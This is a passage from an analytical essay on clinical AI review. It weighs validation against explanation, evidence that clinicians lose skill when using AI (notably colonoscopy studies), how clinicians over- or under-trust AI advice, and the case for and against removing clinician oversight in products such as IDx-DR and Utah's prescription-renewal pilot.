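Some researchers conclude that medicine should stop asking for explanations and demand better testing instead. Nicolson and colleagues quote a call for "rigorous internal and external validation of AI models" as a more direct way to do what explanations are meant to do. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, sets out the related argument that clinicians don't need to know how a tool produces each output if they are satisfied that the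 tool is accurate and reliable. Doctors already prescribe paracetamol, for example, although scientists still debate exactly how it works.

Experiments on heat maps largely support this argument. A validation study can also find errors that no clinician could notice from one case, such as a risk score that is consistently too low.

The best reply is that validating a tool on a population can't show whether a particular patient is an exception. Suppose researchers test a tool on 10,000 people, 100 of whom have had a kidney transplant. If the tool is right for 95.5% of the others but only half of the transplant patients, its overall accuracy is still 95%. A doctor who relies on that figure would greatly overestimate the tool's accuracy for a transplant patient. The researchers could report results for transplant patients separately if they thought to, but they can't list every way a patient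 might be unusual.

However, this reply supports only some kinds of explanation. A heat map wouldn't show the doctor that transplant patients are an exception either. Seeing which facts the tool had used would help her, because she could notice that the transplant wasn't among them. So the case against relying on validation alone supports showing which facts about the patient the tool used much more than it supports showing the model's inner workings.

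Clinicians can therefore probably best review a recommendation when its basis is a rule shown beside the patient's facts, although this conclusion rests more on reasoning than on trials. An LLM's citations can serve the same purpose if the clinician has time to check that the cited passage applies to her patient. A validation summary is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software. Heat maps and lists of inputs are probably most useful to the people who test the software, who can look through thousands of cases and find inputs it shouldn't rely on.

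A developer can show a matching rule only if one exists, which it doesn't for software that finds new patterns in hundreds of facts.

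## Whether using AI erodes the skill that review needs

When software can't show a rule for the clinician to check, she has to judge the scan or the patient herself. She learned to do this through practice, and using the software may now give her less of it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Researchers have begun to measure whether this happens, mostly among doctors who look for growths in the bowel, but their results so far conflict.

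### How a skill could fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate a task and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But someone who only watches no longer practises the task, so she becomes less able to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training their operators, because those operators rarely have to step in.

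She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where an alarm often tells the operator that something is wrong. A radiologist gets no alarm when software misses a nodule, and can detect the failure only by finding the nodule herself.

*Ontological deskilling*, a paper on expertise in precision medicine, describes a common account in which clinicians who delegate a task lose skill because they have fewer chances to repeat it, have their mistakes corrected and consolidate what they have learned. Suppose software marks nodules on a scan before a radiologist opens it. She searches less because the marks draw her eyes to a few spots. She also learns less about her own ability, since nobody can tell whether she would have found a marked nodule without help. If the share of nodules she could find alone dropped from 90% to 70%, her reports might look just as good until the software missed one.

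The same software could also make her better at finding nodules. If she searched the scan first and then switched on the marks, she would learn immediately about any nodule she had overlooked, instead of waiting months for a follow-up scan. *Borrowed or kept?*, an experiment outside medicine, suggests that the order matters. Twenty minutes after a writing session, participants told to adopt an AI's output reasoned worse on their own than people who had never used it, but those who had to commit to a position before consulting the AI did not. The experiment covered only one session, so it can't show whether either effect lasts.

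A hospital can notice deskilling by comparing a doctor's results with her earlier ones. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, says she can in principle recover by returning to the practice she gave up. Never-skilling, a trainee's failure to acquire the skill, is harder to notice and to correct. A trainee who has always read scans marked by AI has no earlier unaided results for comparison. *Deskilling dilemma* argues that doctors who see too few common cases early in their training may never develop the pattern recognition that expert diagnosis needs.

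### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and draw a box around possible adenomas. Hospitals often judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates tend to have a lower risk of later developing bowel cancer.

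Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in an AI trial in which the date determined whether the software was on, so the endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with the colonoscopies the same endoscopists had done in the three months before the software arrived. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to give everyone time to get used to the software.

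The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The comparison covered 1,443 procedures, all without AI:

| | Before the software arrived | After it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
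| Median age of patients | 62 | 59 |
| Share of patients who were men | 38.0% | 45.4% |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell in all four centres, and only four of the endoscopists improved. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

Detection was also surprisingly low with the software switched on. In the same months, the endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies. A randomised trial of the same product had found that it raised detection by about a fifth, so it would have been reasonable to expect a rate of about 34%. Either the endoscopists had got worse even with the software's help, or something else lowered detection that winter whether or not the software was on.

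### Other explanations for the fall

The trial's random allocation doesn't establish whether using AI erodes skill, because it determined only which colonoscopies used AI. All 19 endoscopists used the software, and the study had no comparison group of similar endoscopists who worked without it over the same months.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths. But these figures count only diagnostic colonoscopies, which rose mainly because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, freeing the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The endoscopists may therefore have been no busier overall.

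The suspension matters more because it may have changed which patients were examined. People from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find, and the adjustment for age would not fully correct for that because it only separated patients under 60 from the rest. The change in sex ratio should have had the opposite effect, since men tend to have more adenomas.

One centre also contributed a large part of the fall. Its detection rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%, but Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually high rate tends to come down anyway. In the other three centres combined, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

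*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study a "contested first signal". It argues that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with the other two measures, adenomas per colonoscopy and advanced adenomas, because neither fell significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per colonoscopy did fall by a fifth. Endoscopists also found advanced adenomas so rarely, about once in 16 colonoscopies, that the study could have missed a change of nearly half in that rate.

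The short period is a better reason for doubt. Osmani questions whether someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. On average, each endoscopist did only about 39 of the AI-assisted colonoscopies in the analysis, while still doing nearly as many without AI. The endoscopists more likely changed how they worked than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused without the software. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which people reading mammograms found less when they expected AI support. But their study did not record how long the endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect most of the bowel, so it can't show whether they hurried.

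A change in an endoscopist's habits harms the patient being examined as much as a loss of skill does. But it should be easier to reverse, because the endoscopist still knows how to search.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also called *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". With software watching for polyps, an endoscopist might pay less attention to each frame of the video and more to exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. They consider this safe if hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. It is a reasonable account of what an endoscopist could do with the attention she saves, but the study gives no sign that patients gained from it. Detection of advanced adenomas stayed the same.

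In the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov fear that endoscopists wait for the software to mark growths instead of searching systematically. The software can't mark a growth the camera never passes, and it doesn't warn endoscopists when they haven't examined part of the bowel lining. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

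If the fall is real, it may also weaken earlier evidence in favour of AI. The software appeared to help when compared with unaided detection in the same months (25.3% against 22.4%), but both rates were below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group also used AI on other days, which could have lowered their unaided detection.

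The study is relevant to clinician review because endoscopists have to find the lesions that the AI misses. But it measured their performance when they knew the software was off. When the software is on, the lack of a box may reassure them, and they may search even less carefully. The study also didn't count how many of the AI's misses the endoscopists found or how many false boxes they dismissed, so its result doesn't show how often they catch the AI's errors.

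### Studies that found no decline

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. Other researchers have looked for a similar decline and not found one.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

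| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced endoscopists while it was on. After it was turned off, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The inexperienced group's apparent gain of about four points almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which endoscopist had done each colonoscopy.

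These results are reassuring, but they don't contradict the Polish study. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Polish study, suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the software. Most hospitals that buy such software will keep it, so their doctors' situation is closer to that of the Polish endoscopists.

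The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate decline. The experienced group's result is compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Because the software hadn't improved this group's detection, they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. Among the inexperienced endoscopists, three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), came closer to the Polish arrangement. A hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and researchers followed the results for three years. In 4,712 matched colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved, and those with low rates stayed about the same. The study can't show whether they would have improved more without AI. *Long-term learning and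 not deskilling*, an accompanying editorial, calls the results reassuring but notes that they come from one hospital, that the research team included developers of the software, and that the study left out beginners.

But a letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer when they worked without AI. It suggests that the software distracts them with trivial growths. The patients may also have differed in ways the matching missed, since a box the software draws elsewhere on the screen is unlikely to make an endoscopist overlook many invasive cancers. If the letter is right, though, an endoscopist's detection rate could hold steady while she got worse at finding the growths that matter most.

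### Trainees and other fields

AI can help trainees while they are using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI assistance raised adenoma detection. The review identifies how well trainees later perform without AI as the priority question for future research.

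Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who trained conventionally. But the study looked back at the work of only six people, so a couple of talented trainees in one group could have produced this result.

Radiology trainees could be at greater risk than endoscopy trainees, because software can search a whole image for them, while a trainee endoscopist still has to steer the camera. In the experiments on mammograms and brain scans, inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow wrong marks. Those experiments didn't follow trainees over time, so they can't show whether learning with AI makes the problem worse.

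In radiotherapy, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports signs of deskilling among staff who use AI to plan treatment. Staff said they had become less sharp at planning by hand and at checking the quality of plans, the skill that review needs. The researchers also informally asked a couple of dosimetrists, who work out how to deliver the radiation, to make a plan from scratch, and concluded that their skills had declined somewhat. With so few people and no record of how well they had planned before, the exercise is largely anecdotal.

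Some of the clearest evidence on learning comes from outside medicine. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users had particular trouble finding and diagnosing errors in code, the part of programming most like clinician review.

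The design of an AI tool can affect whether using it erodes skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which unrestricted AI help improved high-school students' results in maths practice but lowered their results when they later worked without it. A version designed to support learning largely avoided this harm. Medical trainees get years of supervised practice, so a few poor lessons with AI may matter less to them, but they may also use the tool for years.

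### An authorisation based on the first day

Manufacturers usually test their products with clinicians who learned to work without such tools. If those clinicians' skills decline, or if trainees who never had the skills replace them, the test results may no longer apply to the people using the product.

Suppose a product is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. In the manufacturer's study, clinicians correct 60% of its 50 errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct outputs. They fix 30 cases and spoil 19, which leaves 39 wrong, 11 fewer than with the software alone. Now suppose that after three years of use they correct only 36% of the errors. They fix 18 cases and still spoil 19, which leaves 51 wrong, one more than with the software alone.

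The size of this decline is hypothetical, and less confident clinicians might also override the software less often. If they overrode only 1% of correct outputs, about 41 or 42 cases would be wrong, slightly more than at the start but fewer than with the software alone. A regulator would need to measure both rates again to know which had happened.

Monitoring the software's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the software still gets 950 cases right. The FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards would help here only if manufacturers also recorded what clinicians decided.

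Performance with AI can also change within a day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract from Montreal, analysed 1,700 colonoscopies by their place in the endoscopist's schedule. With AI, the adenoma detection rate was 49.9% in the first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, it stayed at about 40% throughout. Frequent alerts may have tired the endoscopists, although the drop could instead reflect differences between morning and afternoon patients. Testing only the first three procedures of the day would have shown a benefit of about ten percentage points that did not last.

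### When losing a skill might be acceptable

Medicine has given up skills before. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, the technology improved until surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. A commentator quoted by The Hospitalist says that machines have deskilled people in thousands of small ways and that society has mostly benefited. He adds that no earlier machine could deskill "our attention, our creativity, and our reason".

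The argument for accepting some loss of skill is strong when the tool is much better than the doctor was and is nearly always available. Suppose an endoscopist used to find 70% of adenomas and now finds 85% with AI, but only 50% without it. If the software works 99% of the time, she finds nearly 85% overall, so patients as a group are much better off than before. Rare outages are a fairly weak objection, although a cyber-attack that disabled the software for a month could do serious harm at one hospital. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, raises this risk in the comments collected by the Science Media Centre.

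A hospital still has to confirm that its doctors do better with the tool than they did before they had it. In the Polish study, the detection rate with AI was no higher than it had been before the software was introduced.

This view gives up the doctor's independent check. An endoscopist who can no longer find adenomas by herself can't find the ones the software misses, however reliably it runs. Tanner also quotes Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, who told a Newsweek conference on AI in health care that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Clinicians who feel that way are unlikely to overrule the AI with much confidence. A regulator that accepts the loss of skill should therefore ask for evidence that the product is safe with little help from its user.

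Keyhole surgery differs from AI in that a surgeon usually knows when she needs help. Even if she has never learned to open the abdomen, she can usually see that a patient is bleeding and call someone who has, but an endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma doesn't know that she needs help.

Researchers also depend on doctors' unaided skill to test new software, because a panel of experts often has to supply the right answers. If those experts have spent their careers reading scans with AI, they may miss the same things it does, and a new product could then score well by making the same mistakes.

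## When the clinician's review lowers accuracy

A clinician who has lost skill may accept the software's mistakes, but she can also reject its correct advice. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to distrust a computer's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. According to the formula for team accuracy, the more accurate the software is, the fewer of these false overrides it takes to cancel out the benefit of her corrections.

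### Correct advice that clinicians reject

False overrides are hard to count in a hospital because nobody knows at the time which outputs are correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) compared the output of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs with radiologists' reports on more than 50,000 scans at one health system. The radiologists agreed with the software 97% of the time when it found no clot, but only 84% when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and about 12% by the second.

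These figures include correct rejections. If 16% of the flags were wrong, a perfect radiologist would reject 16% of them. The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned how good the software was, or that they stopped checking it carefully. Some of the rejections may have been mistaken. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected a flag, and in 31% of those cases the radiologist and the software then agreed that there was a clot. But the percentages imply only about 26 such patients, and some of the clots may have been new.

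Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the software's flags and others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients differed a great deal, they can't all have been using the software well.

Doctors are sometimes more willing to change their answers. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American doctors watched a video of an actor with chest pain and answered questions about how they would assess and treat the patient. They could then revise their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% when the patient was a White man, and from 63% to 80% when the patient was a Black woman. Some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the answers, because the trial randomised only which patient the doctors saw and had no group that reconsidered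 without GPT-4. The averages also don't show how many of the remaining mistakes the doctors would have avoided by following the advice.

In another trial led by Goh, published in 2024, physicians could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they gave it the whole case with a carefully written prompt. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it scored 76%. This gap isn't clear evidence that doctors waste good advice, because the physicians weren't reviewing GPT-4's answers. Part of the gap probably came from questions they didn't ask.

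### Why better software did not help radiologists

The most detailed evidence on how clinicians underuse AI comes from an experiment with 227 radiologists, described in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, with both or with neither. Beforehand, the researchers told them how accurate the AI was and showed them 50 examples of its output. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

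The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and a perfect combination of its predictions and the radiologists' judgement would have reached 0.88. In practice, seeing the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy, and it made them about 4% slower. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when they gave a condition a very low probability, and lowered it when they gave an intermediate one.

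Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to their own judgement and to the AI. In their log-odds model, someone who combined the evidence perfectly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave 0.88 to their own judgement and 0.26 to the AI.

For example, a radiologist might put the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI produces an output that is nine times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, the odds should rise to 9 to 4, or a chance of 69%. With the weights from the experiment, she would raise her estimate only to about 34%, and might well send the patient home.

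The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own when it was not. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, and the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, the prediction adds little new information. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, although someone who allowed for the overlap would have lowered them.

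This result is compatible with the experiments on automation bias, in which clinicians followed too many wrong suggestions. A radiologist who moves part of the way towards every prediction will move away from some correct answers and also fail to correct some of her own mistakes. To avoid both errors, she would have to know when to follow the AI, and the radiologists in this experiment didn't. However, the AI dated from 2019, and they had little time to get used to it. About 48% of them did improve with its help.

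### What the reviews found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI alone was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

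A 2025 review by Liu and others covered 52 studies in health care. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the review found clinicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone, or than whichever of the two was stronger. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the same review found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, and that they did better when they considered its output alongside their own assessment than when one delegated to the other. A hospital whose clinicians now work without AI can therefore expect to gain from it, and the comparison with AI alone matters only where AI could lawfully and safely act without a clinician.

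Evidence on LLMs is similar but weaker. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone, but they called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. Averages across such studies are also hard to interpret because researchers define effectiveness inconsistently, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found across 140 studies.

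Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and three co-authors draw a much stronger conclusion in an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who tries to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some areas of medicine by 2030.

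The essay is an opinion piece, and much of its evidence comes from tests that suit AI. Medical Economics describes one in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, compared with 15.9% for physicians on a subset of 302. In another, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In both, someone had already examined the patient and recorded the findings. The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of them also have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

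*Human-AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* reports contrary evidence from a 2025 study by Lam and others, in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. The essay's general principle is well supported, but it applies to a particular task only if the AI is better than the clinician at that task, with the patients and information a clinic would have.

### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

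If a clinician and an AI are good at different cases, a hospital may do better to divide the cases between them. In this hypothetical example, the AI is better at clear cases and the clinician at unclear ones:

| | Cases | AI right alone | Clinician right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 792 (99%) | 768 (96%) |
| Unclear | 200 | 140 (70%) | 170 (85%) |
| All | 1,000 | 932 | 938 |

If the AI decides the clear cases and the clinician decides the unclear ones, 962 decisions are right. If the clinician reviews every output, catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 4% of its correct answers, only about 929 are right, fewer than either would get right alone. Dividing the cases works better because the hospital uses results from earlier patients to decide in advance when to trust the AI, so the clinician doesn't have to guess in each case. She also has five times as long for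 each case she reads.

Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own data. For one common finding on chest X-rays, if missing the disease was very harmful, the best policy gave about half of the cases to radiologists and the rest to the AI. The radiologists did better on most of their cases without seeing the AI's prediction.

The AI may not recognise an unclear case. If it mistook 50 of the 200 for clear ones and got only about 30% of those right, nobody would review its roughly 35 mistakes, and the divided system would get about 935 cases right, slightly fewer than the clinician alone.

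### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a cautious way of dividing mammogram reading between AI and radiologists. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, an AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that, between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to this arrangement and 52,872 to reading by two radiologists without AI.

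The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and screening found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The researchers then waited to see how many women developed an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

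| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. It could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 35% to an increase of 18%. The trial set out to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, and it succeeded.

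Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer women had an interval cancer, so most of the extra cancers that raised sensitivity would not have come to light within two years. Some might have become dangerous later, and finding those early is a benefit. Others might never have harmed the woman, who would then have been treated unnecessarily. Later rounds of screening should show how many belong to each group.

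Even so, MASAI is much stronger evidence than a reader study. As in the NHS experiment, a single radiologist who sees a low risk score might overlook or dismiss a cancer she would have reported without AI, but interval cancers did not rise in MASAI. The trial doesn't show that the AI could clear women by itself, because a radiologist read every mammogram. It also used one AI product and one type of mammography machine, so the result may not hold for a programme with different equipment.

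### A retinal test without a reviewer

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a test for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes causes to the back of the eye. A staff member at a family practice photographs the patient's eyes, and no doctor has to look at the photographs. The software recommends referral to an eye specialist if it detects more than mild disease, and another test in 12 months if it doesn't.

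*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of software that diagnoses from retinal photographs without a clinician's review. The trial included 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed a retina before took the pictures after four hours of training. An independent centre made the reference diagnoses from more detailed images. The software's sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) against a target of 85%, and its specificity was 90.7% against a target of 82.5%. It could give a result for 96% of patients.

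The AI test would miss about 13 of every 100 patients with more than mild disease, and no clinician would be there to notice. The best argument for the test is that many people with diabetes don't have their eyes examined. If specialists found 95% of cases among the patients they saw, but saw only half of all patients, they would find 475 of every 1,000 people with the disease. The software would find 872 if every patient took the test. In a randomised trial of 164 young people by Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), everyone offered the AI test at a diabetes clinic completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist.

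This task is unusually suitable for autonomous AI. The software screens for one disease, and a specialist examines everyone it refers, so only its negative results take effect without review. The disease also usually develops slowly, so most patients the software misses have another chance to be diagnosed a year later. The FDA warned against using the test during pregnancy, when the disease can progress much faster.

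### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing AI on a more time-sensitive task, renewing prescriptions. Deseret News (2026) reported in January that the state had approved a 12-month pilot of software from the company Doctronic. The pilot covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

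Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes how the system is meant to work. The system checks the patient's identity and that she is in Utah, then asks about symptoms, side effects, changes in her health and other medicines. If it finds no problem, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy for a $4 fee. Otherwise, it passes the request to a clinician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

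Utah's Doctronic pilot was not yet autonomous after about three months of use. According to an update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it was still in the first of three phases, in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Testers who deliberately attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

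Sources differ on when a physician may stop reviewing renewals in advance. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* puts the requirement at the first 250 patients, and Dinsmore puts it at the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If the software made a serious error once in 1,000 renewals, 250 renewals would have only a 22% chance of including one. Even if none of the 250 contained a serious error, the rate of such errors could still be about 1.2%.

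Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. For prescription renewals, high agreement could be misleading. If 98 of every 100 requests deserve approval, a program that approved everything would agree with a perfect physician 98% of the time, but it would wrongly renew prescriptions for the two patients who needed help. And if the physician sees the software's recommendation before deciding, some of the agreement may come from automation bias. The state should look mainly at the requests a physician would refuse.

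The software also depends heavily on what the patient tells it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) discussed whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record from her usual provider. The record could show a recent kidney test that she has forgotten, though many doctors also renew prescriptions without seeing another provider's full records.

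### What an autonomous product has to prove

A developer can answer some doubts about a supervised product by pointing to the clinician. Without her, the developer needs evidence of its own:

| Question | What a supervised product may rely on | What an autonomous product needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate enough? | A reader study on old cases | A prospective study of the product alone, with the staff and patients it is meant for |
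| What if the input is poor? | The clinician notices a blurred image or a missing fact | Proof that it refuses to answer, with a count of how often |
| What if the patient is unusual? | The clinician knows the patient | Separate results for important groups, and tests of whether it recognises patients it shouldn't assess |
| How often does it fail badly? | The clinician's catch rate, which the developer may not have measured | Enough cases to find rare errors |
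| Who notices a decline? | The clinicians using it | Regular checks against an independent standard, and someone with the power to stop it |

The IDx-DR trial answered the first two questions well. Rare errors are much harder to assess, because a developer would need about 30,000 cases without a serious failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 10,000. A regulator can reasonably accept fewer cases when an error does little harm or someone will catch it in time, and could use the FDA's proposed axis for the consequences of error to make that judgment.

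The autonomous product can also be the safer choice, because its developer has had to test things that a supervised product's developer could assume.

### Whether to remove the reviewer

The case for removing the clinician's review is strongest when it does more harm than good. Keeping it then costs money, harms patients, and takes the clinician away from people who need her. Where there are too few clinicians, requiring their approval may also leave patients without care, as the retinal trial with young people suggests. Removing the review also makes responsibility clearer, because the developer can no longer blame the clinician for an error she couldn't have seen.

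In one trial cited in the *JAMA* essay, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under a physician. The AI could respond every day, and requiring a physician to approve each change would have removed much of that advantage. But the trial was small, and the AI followed rules that clinicians had set, so it provides little evidence about an LLM that chooses the treatment itself.

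The main argument against removing the review is the risk of rare failures. A program's average accuracy can hide a few catastrophic errors, and every copy of the program may make the same one. If an update caused prescription-renewal software to miss a dangerous combination of drugs, it could approve that combination for thousands of patients before anybody noticed. Individual doctors make such mistakes too, but rarely all at the same time. A reviewer who usually adds nothing might prevent most of the harm from such a failure, provided she was still paying attention.

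Software that was more accurate than clinicians in its developer's tests may not be after a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat a different population. This is a reason to keep some independent check, though clinicians may not need to approve every case. A hospital could have clinicians assess a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers, which would also show whether the AI was still more accurate.

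Accountability is a less decisive reason to keep the clinician's review. A patient harmed by an autonomous system has no clinician to question and may struggle to sue a distant company, so lawmakers would have to settle who pays for harm before removing the review. They can do this, for example by requiring developers to carry insurance, as the American Medical Association has proposed for autonomous AI.

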